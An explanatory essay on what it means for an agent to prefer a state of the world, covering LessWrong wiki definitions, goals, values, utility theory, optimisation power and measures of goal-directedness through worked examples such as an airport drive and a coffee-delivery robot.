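# What it means for an agent to prefer a state of the world: preference, goals, values and dispositions

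## The definition and the words it uses

In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence do what people intend, *preference* is a general word for what an agent wants. An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. In one usage, an agent prefers a state of the world when it steers events into that state in many different circumstances and not by luck, whether or not it has feelings or makes judgements. An agent's preference in this sense includes everything it steers toward, so it is broader than any single goal.

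A short statement of the idea comes from early revisions of the preference page on the LessWrong Wiki, which dates from April 2009 and belongs to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Anyone who logged in could edit the wiki, and several people wrote and rewrote the page, so it is more like a community's working notes than a treatise. But the early wordings are brief and fairly definite, and they can be tested against cases.

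### Three statements from a wiki page

Under the oldest wording, one could say that an entity prefers a certain state if it pushes reality there "across many contexts, not just by accident". The editors wrote "entity" and did not require it to be conscious or able to report what it wants. A context is a set of starting conditions and disturbances under which one can observe or imagine the entity's behavior. By this wording, a cat prefers to be on the warmest chair in the house if it ends up there whichever door it comes in by, and finds the chair again after someone has moved it. Falling asleep there once would not show that preference.

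A later revision dropped that sentence and opened instead with the claim that preference is "a normative side of optimization". *Normative* means concerned with standards, or how things should go rather than how they do go. Optimisation is, roughly, the work of bringing about results that would be unlikely without it. On the plainest reading, the phrase distinguishes two aspects of optimisation, the work itself and the standard it aims to meet. A cook who tastes a soup, adds salt and tastes again is optimising. Her preference is the flavour at which she would stop, a standard that the soup may or may not meet.

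In the third statement, from the same revision, the wiki's editors wrote that preference is roughly the same thing as goals and values, except that the word refers more to "the sum total of all agent's goals and dispositions" than to the separate components. Their one example was an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning that it chooses the action whose results it calculates to be best on average. For such an agent, preference should specify both its utility function (how good it considers each outcome) and its prior (what it believes before seeing any evidence). Including the prior departs from ordinary speech, in which a person's beliefs about tomorrow's weather are not part of what she wants. The editors presumably included it because an agent's utilities alone do not determine what it will do.

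Together, the statements define an agent's preference as the overall aim of its steering, meaning the ordering of states or actions that its goals, values, beliefs and dispositions jointly determine.

LessWrong's *Preference*, which editors last changed in September 2012, no longer contains any of this wording. It describes preference as "a set of attitudes or evaluations" that an agent makes towards an object. It then sets out a programme for machines: extract a user's preferences (for instance, by asking questions), model them mathematically, devise a language to represent them, and reason from the result. The page's subject has shifted from what it means for a thing to have a preference to how a computer might learn a person's preferences.

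Another LessWrong page, *Optimization*, last edited in May 2026 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, still uses "preference" to mean the target of an optimisation process. Its condition for saying that an agent has a preference has become stricter. In the version online at the end of 2024, an agent preferred a state if it gradually guided a process there by searching for specific targets. In the 2026 version, the agent must also model the process, predict where it will go, and choose by how it ranks the predicted outcomes. That would seem to exclude anything that makes no predictions. But the same page says natural selection has an "implicit preference" for better replicators, so the usage is not fully settled even among people who favour it.

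### The vocabulary

A *goal* is a condition to reach or to keep, and any given state either meets it or fails it. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* gives the example of getting Sam coffee, where at the end Sam either has coffee or does not. A *value* is a standing consideration by which states count as better or worse, usually by degrees. Tidiness is a value, since a kitchen can always be a little tidier. Values also conflict with each other. The doctor in *Agent Design Space* has to trade off suffering, life expectancy, money and the chance of a lawsuit against one another.

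A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not the agent has a goal in doing so. Someone who hums whenever she washes the dishes has a disposition to hum, though she may not be trying to achieve anything by it.

*Optimisation* is a process that brings about outcomes high in some ordering which would be improbable without it. Suppose a person puts ten books on a shelf in alphabetical order. Ten books can stand in 3,628,800 different orders, so a random shuffle would give that result about once in 3.6 million tries. LessWrong measures the strength of optimisation by this improbability, in bits:

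optimisation power = log₂(1 / probability of a result at least that good without the process)

For the shelf this comes to about 21.8 bits, compared with 19.9 for a one-in-a-million result. "At least that good" only has meaning relative to an ordering of the possible arrangements, so someone who shelves by colour might see no optimisation in the same ten books.

Yudkowsky's chess example shows why the notion is useful. A spectator watching Magnus Carlsen play an ordinary club member can predict with some confidence that Carlsen will win, but can hardly predict his next move. The spectator predicts the win by supposing that Carlsen wants to win, without having to simulate his thinking.

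A *preference ordering* is a ranking of outcomes or actions from worse to better. A café customer might rank tea above coffee and coffee above hot chocolate. The ranking may contain ties, and it may leave some pairs unranked. A customer who knows she wants tea most can order it without comparing coffee with hot chocolate.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how good each is by the agent's standards. The customer's might give tea 10, coffee 6 and chocolate 5. *How Not to be Stupid* (2009), a LessWrong post for beginners, introduces utility functions as one way to encode preferences as numbers. The numbers need not measure how much pleasure each drink gives her. As long as she knows which outcome each choice will bring, 3, 2 and 1 would encode her ranking just as well.

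When chance is involved, the size of the gaps matters, and explaining how requires two more terms. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent gives to possible worlds before it has any evidence. In everyday use the term is looser. A person who wakes up and puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent before opening the curtains has a prior about today's weather, even though it draws on years of experience. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, another LessWrong post, describes a difficulty with the strict sense. A strict prior should express total ignorance, but there seems to be no way to write one down without building in some information.

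*Expected utility* is the average utility of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the person who has just woken up is planning lunch, and her prior probability of dry weather is 0.7. A picnic is worth 10 to her in dry weather and 0 in the rain, while lunch indoors is worth 6 whatever the weather. The expected utility of the picnic is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is more than 6, so she chooses the picnic if she maximises expected utility. Her ranking of the two *actions* depends on both her prior and her utilities.

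### When numbers can stand for a ranking

We cannot observe people's utilities directly, so we need a justification for assigning these numbers. The standard one is a theorem named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent that ranks gambles, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached. If the ranking obeys certain axioms, then there is a utility function over the outcomes such that the agent ranks one gamble above another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

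LessWrong's oldest revision contained a one-line version of the same thought. In the theorem, the ranking comes first and the numbers represent it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses in its history of the subject. Economists before the twentieth century mostly started from pleasure, and took people to prefer whatever gave them more of it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility lies on an interval scale, like temperature, so the zero and the size of the unit can be chosen freely.

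*Completeness*, one of two axioms that recur in discussions of preference, requires that for any two options the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them equal. People often fail to meet this requirement. Sometimes they could rank the options if they thought about them more. In other cases nothing seems able to settle the question, as in the Encyclopedia's example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

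*Transitivity* requires that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. The best-known argument for it is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any exchange she likes. She starts with A and trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, each time paying ten cents. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. The argument depends on her being willing to pay for the next swap however many she has already made, and a collector who noticed what was happening might refuse.

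Some failures of transitivity also look innocent. In a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first has no sugar and each later cup has one grain more than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbours, but still clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Defenders of the axiom can reply that it describes an ideally rational agent, and that human palates and attention are not ideal. The theorem does not settle that dispute, and it does not guarantee that any utility function fits an agent whose ranking breaks the axioms.

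### Bringing about and judging

The Encyclopedia defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is an evaluation because it concerns what is better or worse, rather than what is the case. It is subjective because it belongs to a person or a group, unlike the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. It is comparative because it always relates one item to another, unlike "good" or "desired", which apply to a thing by itself.

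This definition and the wiki's old one differ less than they seem to. Most philosophers take the items compared to be propositions, so states of the world can figure in both accounts. The wiki's definition refers to preferring a single state, but a comparison is easy to supply. The cat prefers the warm chair to the other places where it could have settled.

The old definition starts from what an agent brings about, while the philosophical one starts from how the agent judges. Either can occur without the other. Someone with a lottery ticket prefers winning to losing, and the Encyclopedia counts this as a real preference although nobody can choose between the outcomes of a draw. Natural selection, on LessWrong's account, moves populations towards better replicators without evaluating anything. A strict follower of the Encyclopedia would have to call selection's "implicit preference" a metaphor.

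Economists have taken various positions between these views. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice, without any reference to mental states. His proposal was influential for a time, but the psychological reading now appears to dominate in economics. Some alignment research still uses the behavioural reading. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), a paper on training AI agents to be neutral about when they get shut down, explicitly adopts "a behavioral notion" of preference, on which preferring X to Y is a matter of what the agent would do. This definition still compares two options, as the philosophers' does, but it doesn't require an inner judgement. One attraction for people who work with machines is that they can observe what a program does without first settling whether it evaluates anything.

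The old definition leaves several terms unclear. A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, so it reaches one state from many starting points, but few people would say that the ball prefers to be there. The definition leaves open what more steering requires. It is also not obvious what the "sum total" of goals, habits and probabilities would mean, since these are different kinds of thing, or whether a habit like humming over the dishes belongs in the total. Finally, "normative" might mean only that a preference sets the standard by which an agent's efforts succeed or fail, or it might mean that the agent has some reason to meet that standard.

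## A drive to the airport: when steering counts as preferring

A ball in a bowl reaches the bottom from many starting points, and the wiki's old definition does not explain why this does not count as a preference. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a case in which somebody is plainly steering. He imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a distant city. He does not know the area, so he cannot predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each junction. Yet before he gets into the car, he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. He would predict it just as confidently if the friend lived across town and took a different route.

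Most predictions don't work like this. An astronomer predicts where Mars will be next year by starting from the planets' present positions and calculating forward. The passenger can predict where the journey will end without knowing the route or even the starting point. But he does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently, and knows the city well enough to drive across it.

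One commenter objected that a pinball's path is also hard to calculate, though everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole, and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" Another commenter gave a good reply. An observer who knows the odds of each bounce can work out that the ball will reach the bottom without thinking about final states. The same method fails for the drive. A passenger who calculated forward by giving each option at each junction a one-in-three chance would expect the car to wander at random and stop almost anywhere. He has to know where the friend is trying to go to predict where the car will end up. The friend may also drive away from the airport for a mile to reach the motorway, whereas water does not flow uphill so that it can flow further down later.

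### How small a target

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) sets out the measure that gave 21.8 bits for the alphabetical bookshelf. The same measure can quantify steering a car. It depends on the share of possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it reached.

Suppose the car could end up at any of 64 places, all equally likely if nobody were choosing, and the friend ranks the airport above the other 63. If he reaches it, the share of places at least as good as the one he reached is 1/64, and the power is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Now suppose he ranks the railway station second, because trains run from there to the airport, and gets only that far. Two of the 64 places are at least as good as the station, so the share is 1/32 and the power is 5 bits.

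When the outcomes are not equally likely, we calculate the share from their probabilities instead of counting them. In a town whose only road leads to the airport, every car that sets off arrives there. The share is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the friend gets no credit for steering.

The ranking does not come from the driver's skill. Two people who know a city perfectly will agree about where each road leads and may still drive to different places. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point about minds in general, arguing that excellent steerers often head for different destinations even though excellent predictors tend to make similar predictions.

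A high score is evidence of steering, but as another commenter pointed out, one also has to ask how probable the outcome would be if an optimiser were at work. If the friend never stops short of the airport when he is trying to get there, then finding the car at the station suggests that he was not trying, even though the station scores 5 bits.

### A ranking chosen afterwards

Yudkowsky himself raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails. How does anyone know that no mind wanted exactly that string? An observer who ranks the string above all others can credit the imagined mind with 30 bits of optimisation power. Likewise, wherever the car stops, the observer can say the driver liked that spot best.

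His answer uses minimum message length, a way of making Occam's razor precise. The best theory is the one that gives the shortest total message when the sender has to state both the theory and whatever the theory leaves unexplained. Statements about what a mind wants and how powerful it is must therefore save more bits in describing what happens than they take to state. In the coin case they don't, because naming the favoured string takes 30 bits and saves only the 30 bits that it would have taken to report the flips.

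Naming one destination out of 64 takes 6 bits. After a single trip, an observer can report "the car went to the airport" or "the driver wants to go to the airport", from which the destination follows. Both reports take 6 bits, so the description in terms of a goal is no shorter. If eight trips from different parts of the city all end at the airport, reporting each destination separately takes 8 × 6 = 48 bits. Naming the goal still takes 6 bits, which makes that description 42 bits shorter.

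That is before the cost of supposing that there is a driver with goals at all. If this costs *c* bits, the net gain after *n* trips is

6*n* − 6 − *c*

With *c* at 20, the observer is 2 bits worse off after four trips than if he had listed the destinations, and 4 bits better off after five. If the eight trips had ended at eight different places, he would have had to name a new goal for each trip and would never have gained anything.

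The friend doesn't have to succeed every time. Suppose he reaches the airport on seven trips and gets lost on the eighth. An observer might theorise that he gets there 90 per cent of the time and is otherwise equally likely to end up at any of the other 63 places. Under that theory, each success takes about 0.15 bits to report and the failure about 9.3, or 10.4 bits for all eight trips. Specifying the goal takes another 6 bits, bringing the total to about 16.4. This is some 32 bits shorter than the plain list, though stating the 90 per cent reduces the saving by a few bits.

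This is why the wiki's definition includes the phrase "across many contexts". Repetition alone would not be enough, because if all eight trips began at the same house and followed the same turns, one list of turns would cover them all. With 20 junctions and three options at each, that list takes about 32 bits, and it predicts every turn as well as the destination. Eight different starting points need eight lists, or about 254 bits, while the goal still takes 6. The goal predicts only the destination and not the turns, but it still does so when the starting point changes.

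A commenter on a 2008 LessWrong post about optimisation noted that an observer who could invent any preference could explain any behaviour, though he added that this seems to cause little trouble in practice. One reply was that most things people describe as optimisers have preferences that last longer than the period of observation. That seems true of people driving to airports, but it is an assumption about the world, and the test would fail for a driver whose aims changed at every junction.

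### Coins, thermostats and bottle caps

If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds a mind but predicts nothing more than saying that it always does. *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore also requires that there be no better description that leaves out optimisation. Yudkowsky suggests that describing a system by its goal tends to work better when people can disturb the system so that they can no longer predict its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

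One could try the same approach on the friend, but a goal explains his driving better. "The car always ends up at the airport" mentions no wants and summarises the eight destinations as briefly as a goal would. However, it doesn't cover how he finds another way when the bridge is closed, or stops for petrol if the tank is low. To include all this, one would have to add so much about what happens in which circumstances that the description would amount to a longer way of stating his goal.

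A thermostat is harder to classify. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* argued that the airport drive is not strange, because every control system behaves this way. With the thermostat set to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but he can't predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. By the wiki's definition, the thermostat seems to prefer a room at 20°C.

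The description test gives a less definite answer. An engineer can say that the device turns the heating on when its sensor reads below 19.5°C and off when it reads above 20.5°C. This rule is about as short as naming the goal, and in some cases it predicts better. If someone puts a hot lamp beside the sensor, the heating stays off and the room gets cold, as the rule implies, whereas the goal would lead us to expect a warm room. But a tenant who has never opened the casing can predict the device's behaviour well enough from the goal.

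In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan uses an even simpler object, the lid on a bottle of water, to argue against a family of definitions. Under these definitions, a system optimises a quantity if that quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or doing something random. Without the lid, the water would evaporate or spill, so the lid counts as optimising for water in the bottle. Filan thinks the lid is just a rigid object, and that whoever designed it did the optimising.

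He concedes that the lid does not refute Yudkowsky, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than any goal could. So he adds the example of his liver, which no one can describe so briefly. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine anything else it could do that would make him much richer. Yet it would be odd to conclude that his liver is optimising his bank balance. One commenter proposed that the liver affects the balance only through his health, so it is better thought of as optimising health. That seems a reasonable repair, but it requires knowing which effects cause which others, and the final outcome alone doesn't show this.

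In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan gives the opposite kind of counterexample to the same definitions. He imagines playing the board game Go and choosing his moves carefully to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would raise his side's chance of winning, even though he is trying to win. So comparing the world with an agent to the world without it is not enough to tell what the agent is trying to do.

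### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) proposes a rival definition that does not start from preferences. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set of starting configurations, which he calls the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so after a disturbance.

One of his examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two. The program begins with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts it to make (*x*² − 2)² smaller. If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, the next steps correct it and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that. Similarly, if someone removes a wall from a building site at night, the builders will rebuild it in the morning. But a satellite that drifts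 slightly off course does not tend to return to its old orbit.

The drive fits this definition well. The system consists of the friend, the car and the streets. The basin includes every address in the city, the target is the airport, and a closed road is a disturbance. Every basin has an edge, and the car would leave this one if it ran out of petrol far from any garage.

Flint and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a ball in a valley is an optimising system. Flint says it is, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley and does so again after a push. He considers it a weak one, since a barrier across the slope would stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball down could lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together withstand many more disturbances. Flint sees this as a difference of degree. The ball fails Yudkowsky's test because "it rolls downhill" already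 describes everything it does. *Defining optimization*, an online discussion of such definitions, calls cases like the ball "boring optimization" and observes that people usually care about optimisation because it is in some way surprising or impressive.

A system can also score high on Yudkowsky's measure without clearly fitting Flint's definition. Suppose a program finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in one step. It picks out the best of a vast number of possible answers, so Yudkowsky's measure gives it a high score. But it doesn't approach the answer gradually, so there is no process to disturb along the way, and it is hard to see how Flint's definition would apply.

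The more important difference for preference may be that Flint describes whole systems and does not need an agent inside them. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers when someone cuts off a branch, but he sees no sense in asking which part of the tree does the optimising. To say that *the friend* prefers the airport, one has to distinguish him from the car and the streets. Flint's measure of retargetability helps here. It is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target. A short phone call can send the friend to a different airport, but someone would have to reshape the valley to make the ball roll somewhere else. Flint uses retargetability to compare optimising systems and does not require them to have it, but it separates the friend from the ball better than robustness does.

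### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea of predicting behaviour by goals into a formal measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In the paper's running example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid with cheese to its left or its right, each with probability ½. The mouse can smell which side the cheese is on, and it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. MEG measures how strongly this behaviour points to a goal of getting the cheese.

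The first step is to write down a causal model with three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse moves, and whether it gets the cheese. The second is to propose a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The third is to work out how a mouse with that utility function would behave. Since real agents make mistakes, MacDermott and colleagues construct a range of model mice, from hopeless to perfect. At each level of success they choose the behaviour with the highest entropy, meaning the most random behaviour that still succeeds that often, so as to assume as little as possible. For a single decision this gives

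P(direction) = exp(β × expected utility of that direction) / (sum of the same term over both directions)

The number β measures how reliably the model mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows the mouse gets closer to always choosing correctly. Negative values describe a mouse that avoids cheese.

The last step is to find the model mouse that best predicts the real one, and to see how far it beats a guess that gives every option the same chance:

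MEG = highest average of [log P(actual move) − log(1 / number of options)]

The best model here also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to β = log 2. With natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random scores log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A model with a 90 per cent success rate would be overconfident and would beat chance by only 0.15. A mouse that always finds the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, or one bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two options.

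Multiplying all the utilities by ten or adding a constant to them does not change the score. Random behaviour scores zero, and so does any behaviour that cannot affect the goal. More surprisingly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the results are an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues note that scores for worse-than-random behaviour could be given a minus sign to distinguish the two.

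If each trip to the airport counts as one choice among 64 places, the perfectly reliable friend scores 6 bits per trip and 48 over eight. MEG does not deduct 6 bits for naming the goal. Instead, to guard against goals made up afterwards, the researcher decides which variables an unknown utility function may depend on and leaves out the agent's own actions. If the actions were included, any agent that never acts at random would get the top score, since one could always say that it wanted to do just what it did. MacDermott and colleagues mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative, which is close to Yudkowsky's approach.

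They tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The more often they made the agent act at random, the closer its score came to zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score measured against this larger goal fell, because more ways of behaving would now succeed, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal. But the score stayed high when they had the algorithm search for the utility function that fitted best. The agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its movements better than the one they had given it.

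These are small experiments, and the calculation may be impractical for large systems. It also requires running different behaviours in the same environment, so a record of what an agent did is not enough. And a goal may predict behaviour well in some situations only because it happens to match the agent's actual goal there. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation might expose such goals, but leave this to future work.

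Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise MEG using odd variants of the mouse example. In one there is no cheese, and in another a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random and optimal behaviour are then the same, so an informal definition might call any behaviour goal-directed. The formula seems to avoid this problem, because if both directions have the same expected utility, every model mouse moves at random whatever the value of β, and the score is zero. Their example with two mice is a stronger objection. If one mouse sees the other run away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may be reasoning about the first mouse too. Methods for handling this exist, but the work they require grows exponentially with the number of possible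 decisions.

### In the system or in the observer

MacDermott and colleagues started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals and other mental states to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*, and the spectator who expected Carlsen to win was taking it. The alternatives are to predict what a system will do from the physics of its parts or from what its designer built it to do.

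If that is all it takes to have a goal, whether something has one seems to depend on who is looking. Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He says his condition that no better description be available is more about the observer's knowledge than about physics. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine and would not need the intentional stance. But it would be strange if the friend stopped preferring the airport because such a mind had started to watch him.

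Filan objects on practical grounds to a definition that depends on the observer's ignorance. He wants to examine a program and tell whether it optimises anything before someone runs it. But a person who has the source code can in principle calculate everything the program will do, so the definition fails in the very case he wants it for. One commenter argued the opposite, that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphise. The commenter's example was bubbles in boiling water, which grow, travel, split and die much as bacteria do, but which nobody thinks of as agents because we know how they work. Filan replied that he fully understands a standard algorithm for choosing among options with uncertain pay-offs, could write it himself, and still thinks that it optimises.

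Filan holds that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works, but it is hard to say which fact. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no one had produced a suitable definition. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone will. Systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so there may be no common feature to find. A goal can also depend partly on things outside the agent, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against Filan. A different method might have succeeded, as they partly acknowledge, and sorting points into two classes is very different from steering a car.

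They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because a score reflects how a system relates to the model someone has chosen for it. The premise seems correct, though the conclusion is too strong. The observer chooses which outcomes to distinguish and which goal to test, but those choices don't determine whether the car reaches the airport from eight different addresses. A mind that could simulate every neuron in the friend's head could also close one road after another in the simulation and find that the car still got there. It might not need the word "preference", but the pattern we use the word for would still be there.

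Deciding how finely to describe the goal remains difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The friend's eight trips fit "he wants to reach the airport" and "he wants his passenger to catch the plane" equally well. Such pairs are hard to separate because, as MacDermott and colleagues prove, an agent whose decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one will score at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later. A new context can sometimes decide the matter. If the airline moves the flight to another airport during the drive and the friend turns round, he was aiming for the plane rather than the original airport. Finding out whether he cares about the plane or about his passenger's gratitude would take a different test.

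## A delivery robot with two goals: how goals and values differ from preference

The driver had a single destination, however precisely we describe it. Many agents have several aims, and a list of those aims may not determine what they will do. *Agent Design Space*, from David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a robot that has to bring Sam a coffee and a banana without making a mess or hurting anyone. Two of these goals, delivering the coffee and not making a mess, are enough to show the problem.

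Poole and Mackworth call bringing coffee an achievement goal, because Sam must have the coffee in some final state. Avoiding mess is a maintenance goal, which must hold in every state the robot passes through. If the robot spills coffee in the corridor and mops it up, the final state is the same as if it had spilled nothing, but it has failed the maintenance goal. So an agent's preference can depend on how a state comes about, as well as on the state itself.

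### Two goals, two options

Suppose the cup is very full and the corridor has a step. The robot can deliver the coffee and spill 20 ml, or stay put. Delivering meets the coffee goal but fails the mess goal, and staying put does the reverse.

Together, the goals rank coffee with no spill highest and a spill with no coffee lowest. But they don't rank the other two results, coffee with a spill and no coffee with no spill, against each other, and those are the only results the robot can bring about.

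One way to settle the matter is to give the robot 10 points for delivering and take away *w* points for every 10 ml it spills:

score = 10 − *w* × (ml spilled / 10)

Staying put scores 0. The table gives the scores for delivering when *w* is 3 and when it is 6.

| Spill | Score at *w* = 3 | Score at *w* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ml | 7 | 4 |
| 20 ml | 4 | −2 |
| 30 ml | 1 | −8 |
| 40 ml | −2 | −14 |

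With a spill of 20 ml, a robot with *w* = 3 delivers and a robot with *w* = 6 stays put. The robots have the same two goals but opposite preferences, so a list of goals isn't enough to determine what an agent prefers. The wiki's "sum total" of an agent's goals therefore has to include how the goals combine.

The two robots usually behave alike. Both deliver if the spill is under about 17 ml, and both stay put if it is over about 33 ml. Someone who had only watched them carry half-full cups would have no reason to think they differed.

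A robot can also combine goals without using points. It could put tidiness strictly first and refuse to move if moving would spill a single drop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other methods, including treating every conflict between goals as a tie. That method would make the robot indifferent between staying put and delivering, whether the delivery spilled 20 ml or one drop, which seems a poor way to treat a drawback as small as one drop.

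Another method is to count how many considerations favour each option. With two goals this gives a tie again, and with three it can produce a cycle. Suppose the robot also has to be quick and quiet, and there are three routes. From best to worst, the routes rank A, B, C for speed, B, C, A for tidiness, and C, A, B for quiet. A beats B on speed and quiet, B beats C on speed and tidiness, and C beats A on tidiness and quiet. The majority ranking is therefore a cycle, even though none of the three separate rankings contains one.

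This is one case of a more general problem. The Encyclopedia cites Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause, who showed in 1986 that no rule for combining such rankings can meet four plausible conditions and always produce a complete and transitive ordering. The points system avoids the problem because it uses the size of each advantage as well as the order.

A programmer chose the robot's weight, *w*. It is less clear where people get their weights. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people assign weights to their reasons while deciding. If he was right, part of a person's preference may not exist until she has to choose.

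### Final goals, instrumental goals and values

To deliver the coffee, the robot has to reach the kitchen, fill a cup and open a door. These are *instrumental* goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. Sam's having coffee is a *final* goal, which the robot pursues for its own sake.

Instrumental goals change with circumstances. If Sam goes home, the robot no longer has a reason to visit the kitchen, though its ultimate goal hasn't changed. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, describes two friends who don't much like mushroom pizza but might still accept one if vegetarians keep offering sausage pizza in exchange. The mushroom pizza becomes less valuable to them as the time for trading runs out, or if they learn there are fewer vegetarians around than they thought.

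Adding instrumental goals to the total would count the same thing twice. Suppose a designer gives the robot a point every time it enters the kitchen. It could earn 20 points by going in and out twenty times, more than it could get from any delivery. The designer meant entering the kitchen to be only a means, but the scoring made it a final goal.

Whether the robot treats tidiness as a goal or as a value also affects what it does. If "no mess" is a goal in the strict sense, the robot has failed once it spills a drop, and that goal gives it no reason to avoid spilling the rest of the cup. Tidiness as a value still gives it a reason to spill less, because 20 ml on the floor is better than 200 ml. The formula above penalizes every 10 ml spilled, so it also replaced the goal of making no mess with a value.

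Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI researchers tend to blur these distinctions. "Reward", the number a learning program tries to maximise, can stand for how desirable a state is in itself, how useful it is as a step towards something else, or a goal. They point out that there are other tools, such as writing a goal as a logical condition and an intention as a partial plan.

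### Hausman's total evaluations

Daniel Hausman's view is the nearest counterpart in the philosophy of economics to the "sum total" view. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman (2012) distinguishes four things people mean by preference. When he says his dog prefers ground beef to dry food, he means the dog enjoys it more. A waiter who asks Jill whether she prefers soup or salad wants to know which she chooses. Racial preferences in hiring give some applicants a better chance, whether or not the employer likes them more. And when Margaret Thatcher preferred one policy to another, she judged it to be better.

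Judgements of this last kind can be partial or total. Thatcher might have objected to state health care for ideological reasons and favoured strengthening the National Health Service for political ones. These are partial evaluations, and they conflict, like the robot's two goals. A total evaluation ranks the policies by everything she considers relevant, and it determines her choice unless she makes a mistake in carrying it out. Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total evaluations.

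Hausman reasons that economists predict choices from preferences, beliefs and constraints alone, so anything else that influences a choice must already be part of the preference. In everyday speech, a woman might say that she would prefer to stay at home but has promised to visit her aunt. In Hausman's sense, if she goes because of the promise, she prefers to go. In *A New Definition of and Role for Preferences in Positive Economics* (2017), Bart Engelen objects that this definition encourages economists to neglect psychology. He would treat a preference as an overall evaluation that is only one of the factors behind a choice.

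Hausman and the wiki both treat preference as the result of combining the parts, which is the point the robot illustrates. The main difference in scope is that Hausman keeps beliefs separate, while the wiki includes the prior.

Erik Angner's *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) rejects Hausman's account and argues that economists do not need an explicit definition of preference. Angner also took Hausman to mean that people form preferences by laboriously weighing every consideration, which he thought cognitive science had more or less refuted. Hausman replied that he had not meant this, though he admitted that some of his wording suggested it. By "total" he meant the opposite of "partial", and a total ranking can be careless or rest on a whim. Nobody has a complete and consistent ranking of everything, but economists assume one as an idealisation, which works tolerably well when the options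 are few. This seems a good reply, and it makes Hausman's account easier to apply to a robot whose *w* someone set without much thought.

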